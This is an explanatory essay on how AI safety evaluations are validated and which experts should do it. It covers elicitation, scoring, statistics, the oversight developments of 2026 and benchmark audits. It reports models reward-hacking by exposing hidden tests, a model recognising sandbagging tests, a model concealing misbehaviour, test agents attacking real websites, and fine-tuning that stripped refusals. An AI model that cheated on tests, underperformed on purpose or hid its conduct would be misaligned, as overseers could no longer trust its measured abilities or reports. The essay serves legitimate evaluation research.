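# Who should validate AI safety evaluations, and what expertise it takes

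## What has to be checked when a safety evaluation is validated

A safety evaluation is a test or study of an AI model, or of the safeguards around it, whose result a developer uses to support a claim about risk, called a safety claim. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these evaluations on frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems. Some evaluations measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a person through making a weapon. Others examine behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its users. Validation means checking whether the design, conduct and results of an evaluation support the safety claim, and a validator is any person or body that does this checking, whatever their field.

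People disagree about which field the validators of safety evaluations should come from. Model evaluators are machine learning specialists who test AI models. Subject experts work in the field a test covers, such as virology or mathematics. Security specialists study how attackers get around defences. Measurement scientists study what test scores mean, and come from psychometrics, statistics or experimental behavioural science. Others would give the work to accredited auditors or public bodies.

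### Running a test, repeating it and validating a claim

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes several ways an outsider can confirm a company's work. In replication testing, the assessor reruns the company's evaluations, ideally with the same prompts and scoring. This can expose a bug in the original run, or a score that shifts when someone rewords a question slightly. In a methodology review, the assessor runs no tests but examines whether the company's tests measure what the company thinks they measure. In a holistic review, the assessor examines the company's reasoning from the results to its conclusion about safety.

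These checks catch different faults. Replication repeats any flaw in the design, so a badly chosen test can give the same misleading answer every time. A review of the design on paper misses mistakes that testers made while running the test. The Forum also describes outside assessors who test a model with their own methods, which can provide separate evidence for or against a claim. Other assessors are hired by a company to supply extra expertise or capacity, but their work is part of the testing and does not by itself validate it.

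A project at OpenAI shows how validating an evaluation differs from testing a model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks in which staff of Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, work on site and study the company's tests more than its model. They judge the scope and quality of OpenAI's own evaluations for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend).

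### One claim and its six links

A developer might claim that its model gives an untrained person no material help in producing a known biological agent. Developers do make similar judgments. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial digest of an Anthropic system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model), one of the company's thresholds is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Suppose the developer bases its claim on a set of written questions for the model and an exercise with 40 volunteers, half using the model and half using only a search engine. Six links connect that study to the claim: the threat scenario, the test tasks, the running of the test, the scoring, the statistical inference, and the step from the test result to risk in the world.

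The threat scenario specifies who the attacker is, what they want and what they could do without the model. "Untrained" might mean a person with no scientific training, or a biology graduate who has never worked in a laboratory. "Known" excludes new agents, which Anthropic treats in its risk reporting as a separate threat model. "Material" has to be judged against a baseline of what the attacker could do without the model. A developer who assumes one person working for a weekend may get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to a small group working for a year. Biosecurity specialists and people who have studied real attackers would notice this, but a machine learning engineer might well miss it.

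The wording of a claim can also change, and a validator who looks only at test scores would miss it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says in its report that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift (added capability) but do not meet the new threshold.

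No responsible developer will have volunteers make a dangerous biological agent, so evaluations use substitute tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of questions about pathogens, which may capture the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. If the questions leave out the practical steps at which beginners usually fail, neither a high score nor a low one is good evidence of that ability. Checking construct validity takes both subject experts, who know where beginners get stuck, and measurement scientists, who know how to find out whether test scores predict performance outside the test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what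 assessors want. The form of the task also matters. An Anthropic paper of November 2026 argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

Model evaluators can contribute most to checking how the test was run. They would look at elicitation, which is the testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do through tools, prompts, training and computing budget. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. The testers may have left the model's refusals in place, allowed too few attempts or withheld a tool that any customer could add. If the test used volunteers, they may have had only an hour to learn a system that a determined attacker would use for months. Security specialists would check whether the model could reach the answers or other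 computers from inside the test environment.

Models may also respond to signs of who is testing them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment, reported by Transluce in August 2026, in which researchers kept the tasks the same but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI company. Tests by a developer's own staff could therefore understate how much the model would help other users.

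Scoring introduces different errors. A marker who has never done the work can pass a fluent plan that contains a fatal mistake, and a marker using a rigid answer key can fail a sound but unusual plan. Developers often use a second AI model as the marker, which adds that model's mistakes to the result. Subject experts would spot the wrongly marked plans. A behavioural scientist would check whether two experts give the same answer the same mark, and whether the markers knew which volunteers had access to the model.

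The next thing to check is the statistical inference. Suppose three of the 20 volunteers without the model succeed, and five of the 20 with it. The gap of ten percentage points is far from statistically significant, and the developer might report that the model made no difference. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs roughly from minus 15 points to plus 35, so the data are consistent both with a useless model and with one that raises a beginner's chance of success from 15 per cent to 50. A statistician would object that failing to find an effect is weaker than showing that any effect is small. To support "no material help", the developer would have to state in advance how large an effect counts as material and then show that the whole interval lies below it.

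Even a faultless study covers only 40 people and one version of one model, but the claim is about everyone who will ever use it. An effect too rare to appear among 20 volunteers may matter among millions of users. People may find ways around the safeguards, or someone may steal the model and remove them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for judging overall risk from a component tested in isolation, and they warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. Security specialists are the most likely to notice that a safeguard will fail. Risk analysts and biosecurity specialists would ask what an attacker needs besides a plan, and how hard it is to get.

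### What a broken link does to the claim

If a link is broken, the evaluation no longer supports the claim, but this does not show that the claim is false. This follows from Bayes' rule, under which the odds that a claim is true after a test equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of the result if the claim is true and divided by the probability of the result if the claim is false.

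Suppose a sound test returns "no help found" 95 per cent of the time for a harmless model and 10 per cent of the time for a dangerous one. A reader who began at even odds that the model was harmless should, after that result, think it about 90 per cent likely. If the elicitation was so poor that the test would return "no help found" 95 per cent of the time for either model, the reader should stay at even odds. Taking the result as a sign of safety would then be treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among the flaws that reviewers find in safety arguments.

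METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI systems that automate AI research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion of "very low" risk, which leaves open whether the risk is in fact very low. Much of the underlying evidence was not public, including internal test suites and a survey of how the company used the models.

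What a developer should do when a safety claim loses its support depends on who bears the burden of proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, rising test scores meant that the company "could no longer confidently rule out" the model helping people with basic science backgrounds who tried to develop such weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model gave such help, but it turned on stricter protections as a precaution.

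### Who does the checking now

Kumari notes that companies still do much of the testing themselves, using automated tests and staff who deliberately try to break the safeguards. In-house teams know their systems best and can fix a fault before release, but they also work for the organisation that wants to release the model.

METR has the widest reach of the non-profits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apollo Research looks for models that work covertly against their developers' intentions, and SecureBio specialises in biological risk. Commercial firms now test models as well. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced work with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting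 firm Accenture, and said that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic also said that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. Governments test models too. Britain has an AI Security Institute for this purpose, and the United States has a voluntary framework for government cybersecurity evaluations, which Tam mentions in *United States*, a survey of the law.

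An outside reviewer brings different methods and has less incentive to accept the result, but usually has access to less information. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly accessible products. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's finding on chemical and biological risk for Claude Mythos 5.1, faced this limit. It concluded that the finding relied largely on subjective evidence and called for third parties with access to the non-public data to verify the key claims.

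Some reviewers do get such access. For a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Even with access, reviewers can run short of time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated a security incident at OpenAI in 2026 had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they gave a large share of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers.

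### The events of 2026

That incident was one of several that made outside checking a public issue. During the summer, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites, including Hugging Face, where developers share models. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), create a framework for "independent verification organizations" and a state registry of AI auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* adds that Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require evaluators inside the leading companies.

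On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies so that others could verify the slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company as well. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

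Some of these promises became contracts in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its employees. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a lab that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was among the critics who found the terms narrower than Altman had promised, but he thought the assessors were well chosen. California sued OpenAI the same month. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

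On 3 December the accord's signatories met administration officials and agreed to deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for hiring an external auditor to monitor model safety, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for the companies' own minimum internal standards. Binding duties will arrive more slowly. New York's frontier AI law takes effect in January 2027, Tam writes, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Bills in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, which would place outside evaluators in the leading labs, had not become law by late November.

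### Where the views part

Krywko points out that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of an AI company. Without one, a validator's method has to rest on the approval of other experts, so whether it passes depends on whose approval counts. Lawyers use the term "relevant community" for the group whose acceptance of a method matters to a court or profession. Model evaluators might accept a set of multiple-choice questions as a fair test of biological skill, but virologists might reject them.

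There is also disagreement over whether specialists can divide a broad claim among themselves. The claim about biological agents calls for at least four kinds of expert. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish where their conclusions differ. Neither proposal assigns responsibility for the overall conclusion. The specialists who check the scoring may assume, for example, that the volunteers were as untrained as the threat scenario requires, when nobody has checked. A lead reviewer, a person or body that coordinates the specialists and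 is responsible for the overall conclusion, could close such gaps, if anyone can take responsibility for work outside their own field.

An outsider who cannot judge the evaluation will also struggle to judge the validator. Legislators and judges have to rely on signs such as credentials, past findings and independence, meaning that the validator does not depend financially, professionally or socially on the company whose claim is under review. These signs can conflict. *SecureBio*, another unofficial digest of Anthropic's documents, credits the organisation SecureBio with helping to develop several of the biology evaluations for one of Anthropic's models. SecureBio is now reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It probably knows Anthropic's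 biology tests as well as any outsider, but it also has an interest in those tests being judged good because it helped develop some of them.

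## The case for specialists in testing AI models

The argument for putting model evaluators in charge is that a score is hard to interpret for anyone who did not see how the testers got it. A few years ago a typical test was a list of questions, and a reader could compare the model's answers with the key. Many current tests give the model a computer, tools and a long task. The result then depends partly on the harness, the software that lets the model use tools, track what it has done and recover from mistakes. If the testers choose a poor harness, or don't notice that the model gained credit through a trick, the score can be badly wrong. Virologists and statisticians who reason from it will then be wrong too, however good they are at their own work. On this view, somebody who tests models for a living has to check the score before anyone else relies on it.

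### How testers arrive at a score

METR's best-known measurement involves many decisions that the final number doesn't show. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how evaluators first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, about 1,000 runs in all. Keeping the two sets apart stops them from tuning the harness to the tasks used for the measurement.

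Software and staff check these runs for signs of cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones. METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the chance of success to the time a human needs for the task, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment breaks down or tasks need repair.

Long tasks are scarce. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. If a model succeeds at nearly all shorter tasks, the estimate of how long a task it can complete depends heavily on those 31, and judging a handful of runs differently can change it by many hours.

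### Which claim the test can support

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks testers to state what kind of claim their setup is meant to support. It distinguishes three kinds, each needing a different setup and different evidence.

| Claim | Setup | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | Harness, tools, elicitation methods, budget, cost and time, and why the setup is a fair proxy for the ability |
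| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, cost and known limitations |
| The safeguards withstand a certain attacker | The strongest credible attack that this attacker could mount | The safeguards tested, the attack strategy, the harness and the effort allowed |

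A test that works well for comparing models can still underestimate what one of them can do. METR's time horizons suit comparison because they use common tasks, common scoring and a small set of harnesses. But a standard harness may lack a feature that a particular model needs to do its best. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated network attacks when the harness condensed the earlier part of a long session, which kept the important details available. Without that feature, the testers would have underestimated the model. A validator who had never built a harness might not think to ask about such a feature.

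The playbook does not settle how to test claims about a model's tendencies, such as whether it would sabotage its users' work. OpenAI also has a stake in how others test its models. It asks outsiders who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool, because it says its users rely on the same interface.

### How a score goes wrong

The simplest cause of weak elicitation is a small budget. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. It measured the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, according to OpenAI. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's account of the study,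 describes the gains as log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in budget adds roughly the same amount to the score. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, so AISI had no natural place to stop. OpenAI recommends that testers call a result a lower bound when the score is still rising with the budget.

In another AISI study, reported by The Decoder, extra budget helped most when the model could check its own work by running code or trying an exploit. On a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within the standard budget. An experienced evaluator would therefore be more suspicious of a low score in hacking than in medicine.

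A low success rate can also look more reassuring than it should. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. If that is the true rate, an attacker who can keep trying needs ten attempts on average. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on what each attempt costs and whether the defenders notice the failures. The playbook therefore recommends that testers consider reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

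Refusals can completely hide a model's abilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss model long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to stop refusing, it did better than human experts, who scored about 20 per cent. Someone who saw only the score of zero might conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

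Reward hacking usually raises a model's score. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had used shortcuts to succeed on some runs, and when METR stopped counting those runs as successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

METR faced a harder case in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task, the model's interim submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally marks such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded the runs, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes,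 the estimate exceeded 270 hours.

Each way of counting has a flaw. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so marking the run as a failure can understate its ability. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

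Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. A reader who saw only that figure would have thought GPT-5.6 Sol unremarkable, while one who saw only the 270-hour figure would have thought it far beyond any rival. Only people who had read the runs could know that neither conclusion was safe. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for using specialists.

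Contamination means that the tasks or their answers were in the model's training data, or that the model can find them online during the test. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser but blocked sites that held solutions to the hacking challenges. For the biology tests, it also used software to flag possible cheating and had people review every flagged run. New tasks offer better protection. For one biology test, scientists wrote out laboratory procedures they had used themselves and that did not appear online, then described what happens when someone gets a step wrong.

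Some tasks are broken because a file is missing, a service keeps failing, the instructions omit a detail that the scoring requires, or the answer key is wrong. Subject experts are best placed to find errors in the answer key. Most broken tasks lower a model's score, but a task that leaves its answer in a file the model can open raises it. When METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, it changed or removed some because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring contained errors, or a model could easily cheat.

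A model may also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by giving it tests where a high score might lead the developer to remove an ability or block the model's release. The model still did well, scoring 99.6 per cent in one test where it had an incentive to score below 50 per cent. But when Apollo read the model's reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs in 52 per cent of the samples with the incentive that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether its aims match its developers'). It found none in the matching samples without the incentive. In some samples, the model even identified the exercise as a sandbagging test. It may therefore have behaved well because it recognised the situation.

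The 52 per cent figure is for that one test, and the share across all of Apollo's samples was 22.1 per cent, according to OpenAI. Forkast reports that in a later comparison the rate fell from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5 to 16 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fall like this is hard to interpret, because the model may suspect a test less often or may only mention it less often.

METR raises a similar worry about bad behaviour in general. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, and it says that nobody can rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems. So a specialist who can test only the finished model may be unable to tell whether it behaves better or has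 learned to hide its misbehaviour.

### The review of gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 gave model evaluators a chance to validate a developer's method without repeating its tests. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and train it further. Because OpenAI could not take the model back or stop people from removing its refusals, it wanted to know whether an attacker could train the model to reach the company's "High" threshold in biology or hacking. A model reaches the biology threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

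Wallace and colleagues describe how OpenAI's researchers played the role of an attacker. The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They also trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another to solve hacking challenges. They assumed the attacker had strong machine learning skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

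OpenAI did not ask outsiders to repeat this work because, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and skills to do it. Instead, it engaged three reviewers to assess the methodology: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied how well AI agents can hack.

The reviewers read an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and harnesses. They also read transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another OpenAI model that had already gone through the malicious training, and questioned the paper's authors in a one-hour session. According to METR (2025), a recommendation had to improve elicitation or add a test, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the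 model's abilities as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it.

METR noticed that one of the four biology tests was especially important: ProtocolQA, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3, an earlier model close to the High threshold, had beaten the human experts on the other three tests but not on this one. If gpt-oss matched the experts on ProtocolQA as well, OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that gpt-oss fell below the threshold. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, and for training data that resembled it more closely so that gpt-oss had a fair chance to do well.

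Both requests led to changes. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI reran all of them on a corrected version. It also trained gpt-oss on procedures that o3 had inserted errors into, and built a new test of the same skill from unpublished procedures. gpt-oss still fell short of the experts on both tests. These results supported OpenAI's claim much better than the evidence in the first draft, because the researchers had now tried directly to make the model succeed.

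The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says in the accompanying model card that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent. OpenAI separated failures caused by refusals from failures of ability, showed how scores changed with more attempts, and stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have. METR made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth.

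OpenAI explained why it had rejected three urgent recommendations. The first was to use a stronger harness in every test, which the company expected to bring little further gain. The second was to compare open and closed models differently when some of them refuse. The third was to stop using ProtocolQA in decisions about the threshold, because it covered real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, saying that no other gave the same information.

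OpenAI partly addressed METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model High. It first replied that it made a holistic judgment. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology but did not share them. METR could therefore help improve the scores but could not check the rule OpenAI used to turn them into a safety claim. METR's account also needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

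The biology version of the trained model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it was a point ahead. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. SecureBio also tested a maliciously trained version and ranked it below o3, so part of the result has independent support. The review improved the method, but nobody outside OpenAI repeated the training, so outsiders still had to trust that the company had followed the method as described. Wallace and colleagues also concede that larger training sets and better harnesses might have drawn more capability out of the model.

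### Objections to giving evaluators the lead

The specialists' methods are still new. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, called the science "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. Evaluators have learned much since then, but they still revise their results. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its time horizons in March 2026 and now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* uses better prompts and statistics to update figures on test awareness that OpenAI had already published. In May 2026, AISI researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* warned against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure of ability.

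Evaluators found many of these faults themselves and published them. Validators from another field would have to work with the same immature methods and would probably notice less. This is a good reason to include evaluators in any validation, but a weaker reason to treat their conclusions as final. For example, METR could not determine how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was from its own measurement, and had to rely on a trend and on scores from the developer.

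Evaluators may also share assumptions, because they use one another's tools and ideas. METR now runs its tests on Inspect, software that AISI built. AISI estimates time horizons for hacking, a measure that METR introduced for software tasks, and has used 211 of METR's tasks in its own research. When AISI finds its results consistent with METR's, some of the agreement may come from these shared tools and methods. On the other hand, common tools make results comparable and let more people find errors. Evaluators also look at different things, since Apollo searches a model's reasoning for signs of deception while METR mostly measures the length of tasks. This answers part of the objection, but a reviewer with different training would still be more likely to question an assumption that all the evaluators share.

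The objection that evaluators may not know whether a task resembles real harm is harder to answer. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most professional work. METR also found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. AISI's simulated networks lack many of the defences of real ones, so AISI limited its conclusion about GPT-5.5 to small, poorly defended networks that an attacker can already access. In these cases the evaluators knew enough about software and networks to see how their tests differed from real conditions.

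Biology is further from evaluators' training. The dispute over ProtocolQA was about whether finding an error in a written procedure is good evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory. An evaluator can confirm that the model had a fair chance, did not cheat and had not seen the answers, and still be unable to answer that question. AISI says that evaluators should work with domain experts to validate tasks that stand in for dangerous ones.

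Evaluators can hire specialists, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It gave a panel of them a version that did not refuse requests, let them try their own biological scenarios, and asked how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. The evaluators arranged the test, but the specialists made that judgment. The case for model evaluators is therefore a good reason to let them reject a score, but not to let them accept a safety claim on their own, because even an accurate score can be a poor measure of the danger.

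## The case for experts in the subject tested

A validator can read every run and catch every shortcut but still approve a test that measures the wrong thing. Subject experts look for errors in the threat scenario, the test tasks and the answer key. If the key is wrong, correct answers can be marked as mistakes.

Biology shows why the choice of tasks matters as much as the answers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out that common biology benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) test factual knowledge and short problems on a screen. They leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing the work and find hard to write down. Experts also write the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know enough to ask them or to notice a bad reply.

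Much of the evidence for involving subject experts comes from people who rechecked well-known benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks measure general ability, but safety evaluations often use the same kinds of questions and scoring, so they can contain the same faults.

### Rechecking Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 very hard questions in more than 100 subjects. Nearly 1,000 people wrote them, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. Contributors tested each question on several leading models and could submit it only if the models failed, though one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. About 13,000 questions passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees then rated questions in their own fields, but the organisers did not expect them to verify a solution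 if it would take more than five minutes.

Removing the questions that models answer correctly raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and supply a wrong answer for 50 of them. If models can answer 85 per cent of the sound questions, about 140 sound questions remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones also remain, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Faulty questions then make up about a quarter of the set, up from 5 per cent, and a five-minute review is unlikely to find most of them.

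In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used independent subject experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about 50 per cent. The other 20 per cent depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of the questions.

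The exam's organisers responded with their own figures. They had audited two samples of 300 questions, removing or revising similar questions between rounds, and had let the questions' authors answer objections. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts still disagreed with 15.4 per cent of the public set. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement with about 18 per cent. That figure would rise to 25 per cent if one dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question, a rule the organisers consider close to FutureHouse's method.

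Some of the gap between 18 and 29 per cent therefore comes from the rule for counting a question as faulty. Phan and colleagues defend the stricter rule with cases where one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper, or a basic concept, that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. They also say that some questions draw on the contributor's own experiments, which a literature search may not confirm. That is a fair reason not to treat FutureHouse's figure as a plain error rate, but it also means that validators may have to trust the contributor on some answers. Even by the organisers' own count, experts disputed more than one answer in seven.

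Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions for Alibaba, a Chinese technology company that develops its own models. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams worked separately on corrections, and the project certified 1,143 revised versions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or because no one on the project had the knowledge to check them.

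The reviewers accepted a question only if they saw no serious ambiguity in it, so the 1,832 answers were not necessarily all wrong. After the revision, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. The faults had made the models look less able than they were, which in a safety evaluation could hide a dangerous ability.

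### Faults that earlier screening missed

Mathematics should be easier to check, because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is valid. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. On 12 June 2026, Epoch released an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, from an original set that must have had 350. In the hardest section, 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal.

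The difficulty of the problems probably explains much of this. A typical one takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Anyone checking an answer independently has to repeat much of that work. The 42 per cent figure shows that many faults can remain after experts write and vet the problems. It doesn't show how far off earlier scores were, because Epoch's changelog doesn't separate wrong answers from badly worded problems.

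SWE-bench Verified had been checked more systematically. Each of its problems gives a model some code and a description of a fault in it. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. In 2024, OpenAI asked expert software engineers to review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three engineers reviewing each problem independently. It kept the 500 that did best in the review and used them to track progress in coding, which it treats as part of its policy on dangerous capabilities.

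OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company re-examined the benchmark, selecting 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent).

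In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions over details that the description did not specify. One test required a function name that the description did not mention, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose a different name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests were too broad. A model might be asked to fix one bug in a piece of mathematical software and then fail because the tests also covered two others. Another 5.1 per cent had other faults.

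The rate of faulty problems across all 500 is probably lower, because OpenAI had deliberately picked problems that its model found hard, and unfair tests can make a problem hard. The 82 faulty problems alone still make up about 16 per cent of the full set, and three experts had approved each one.

The audit also helped expose contamination. GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not name, and the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes. An engineer who knew the description was incomplete could see that the model had probably remembered the solution.

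### How many experts, and how specialised

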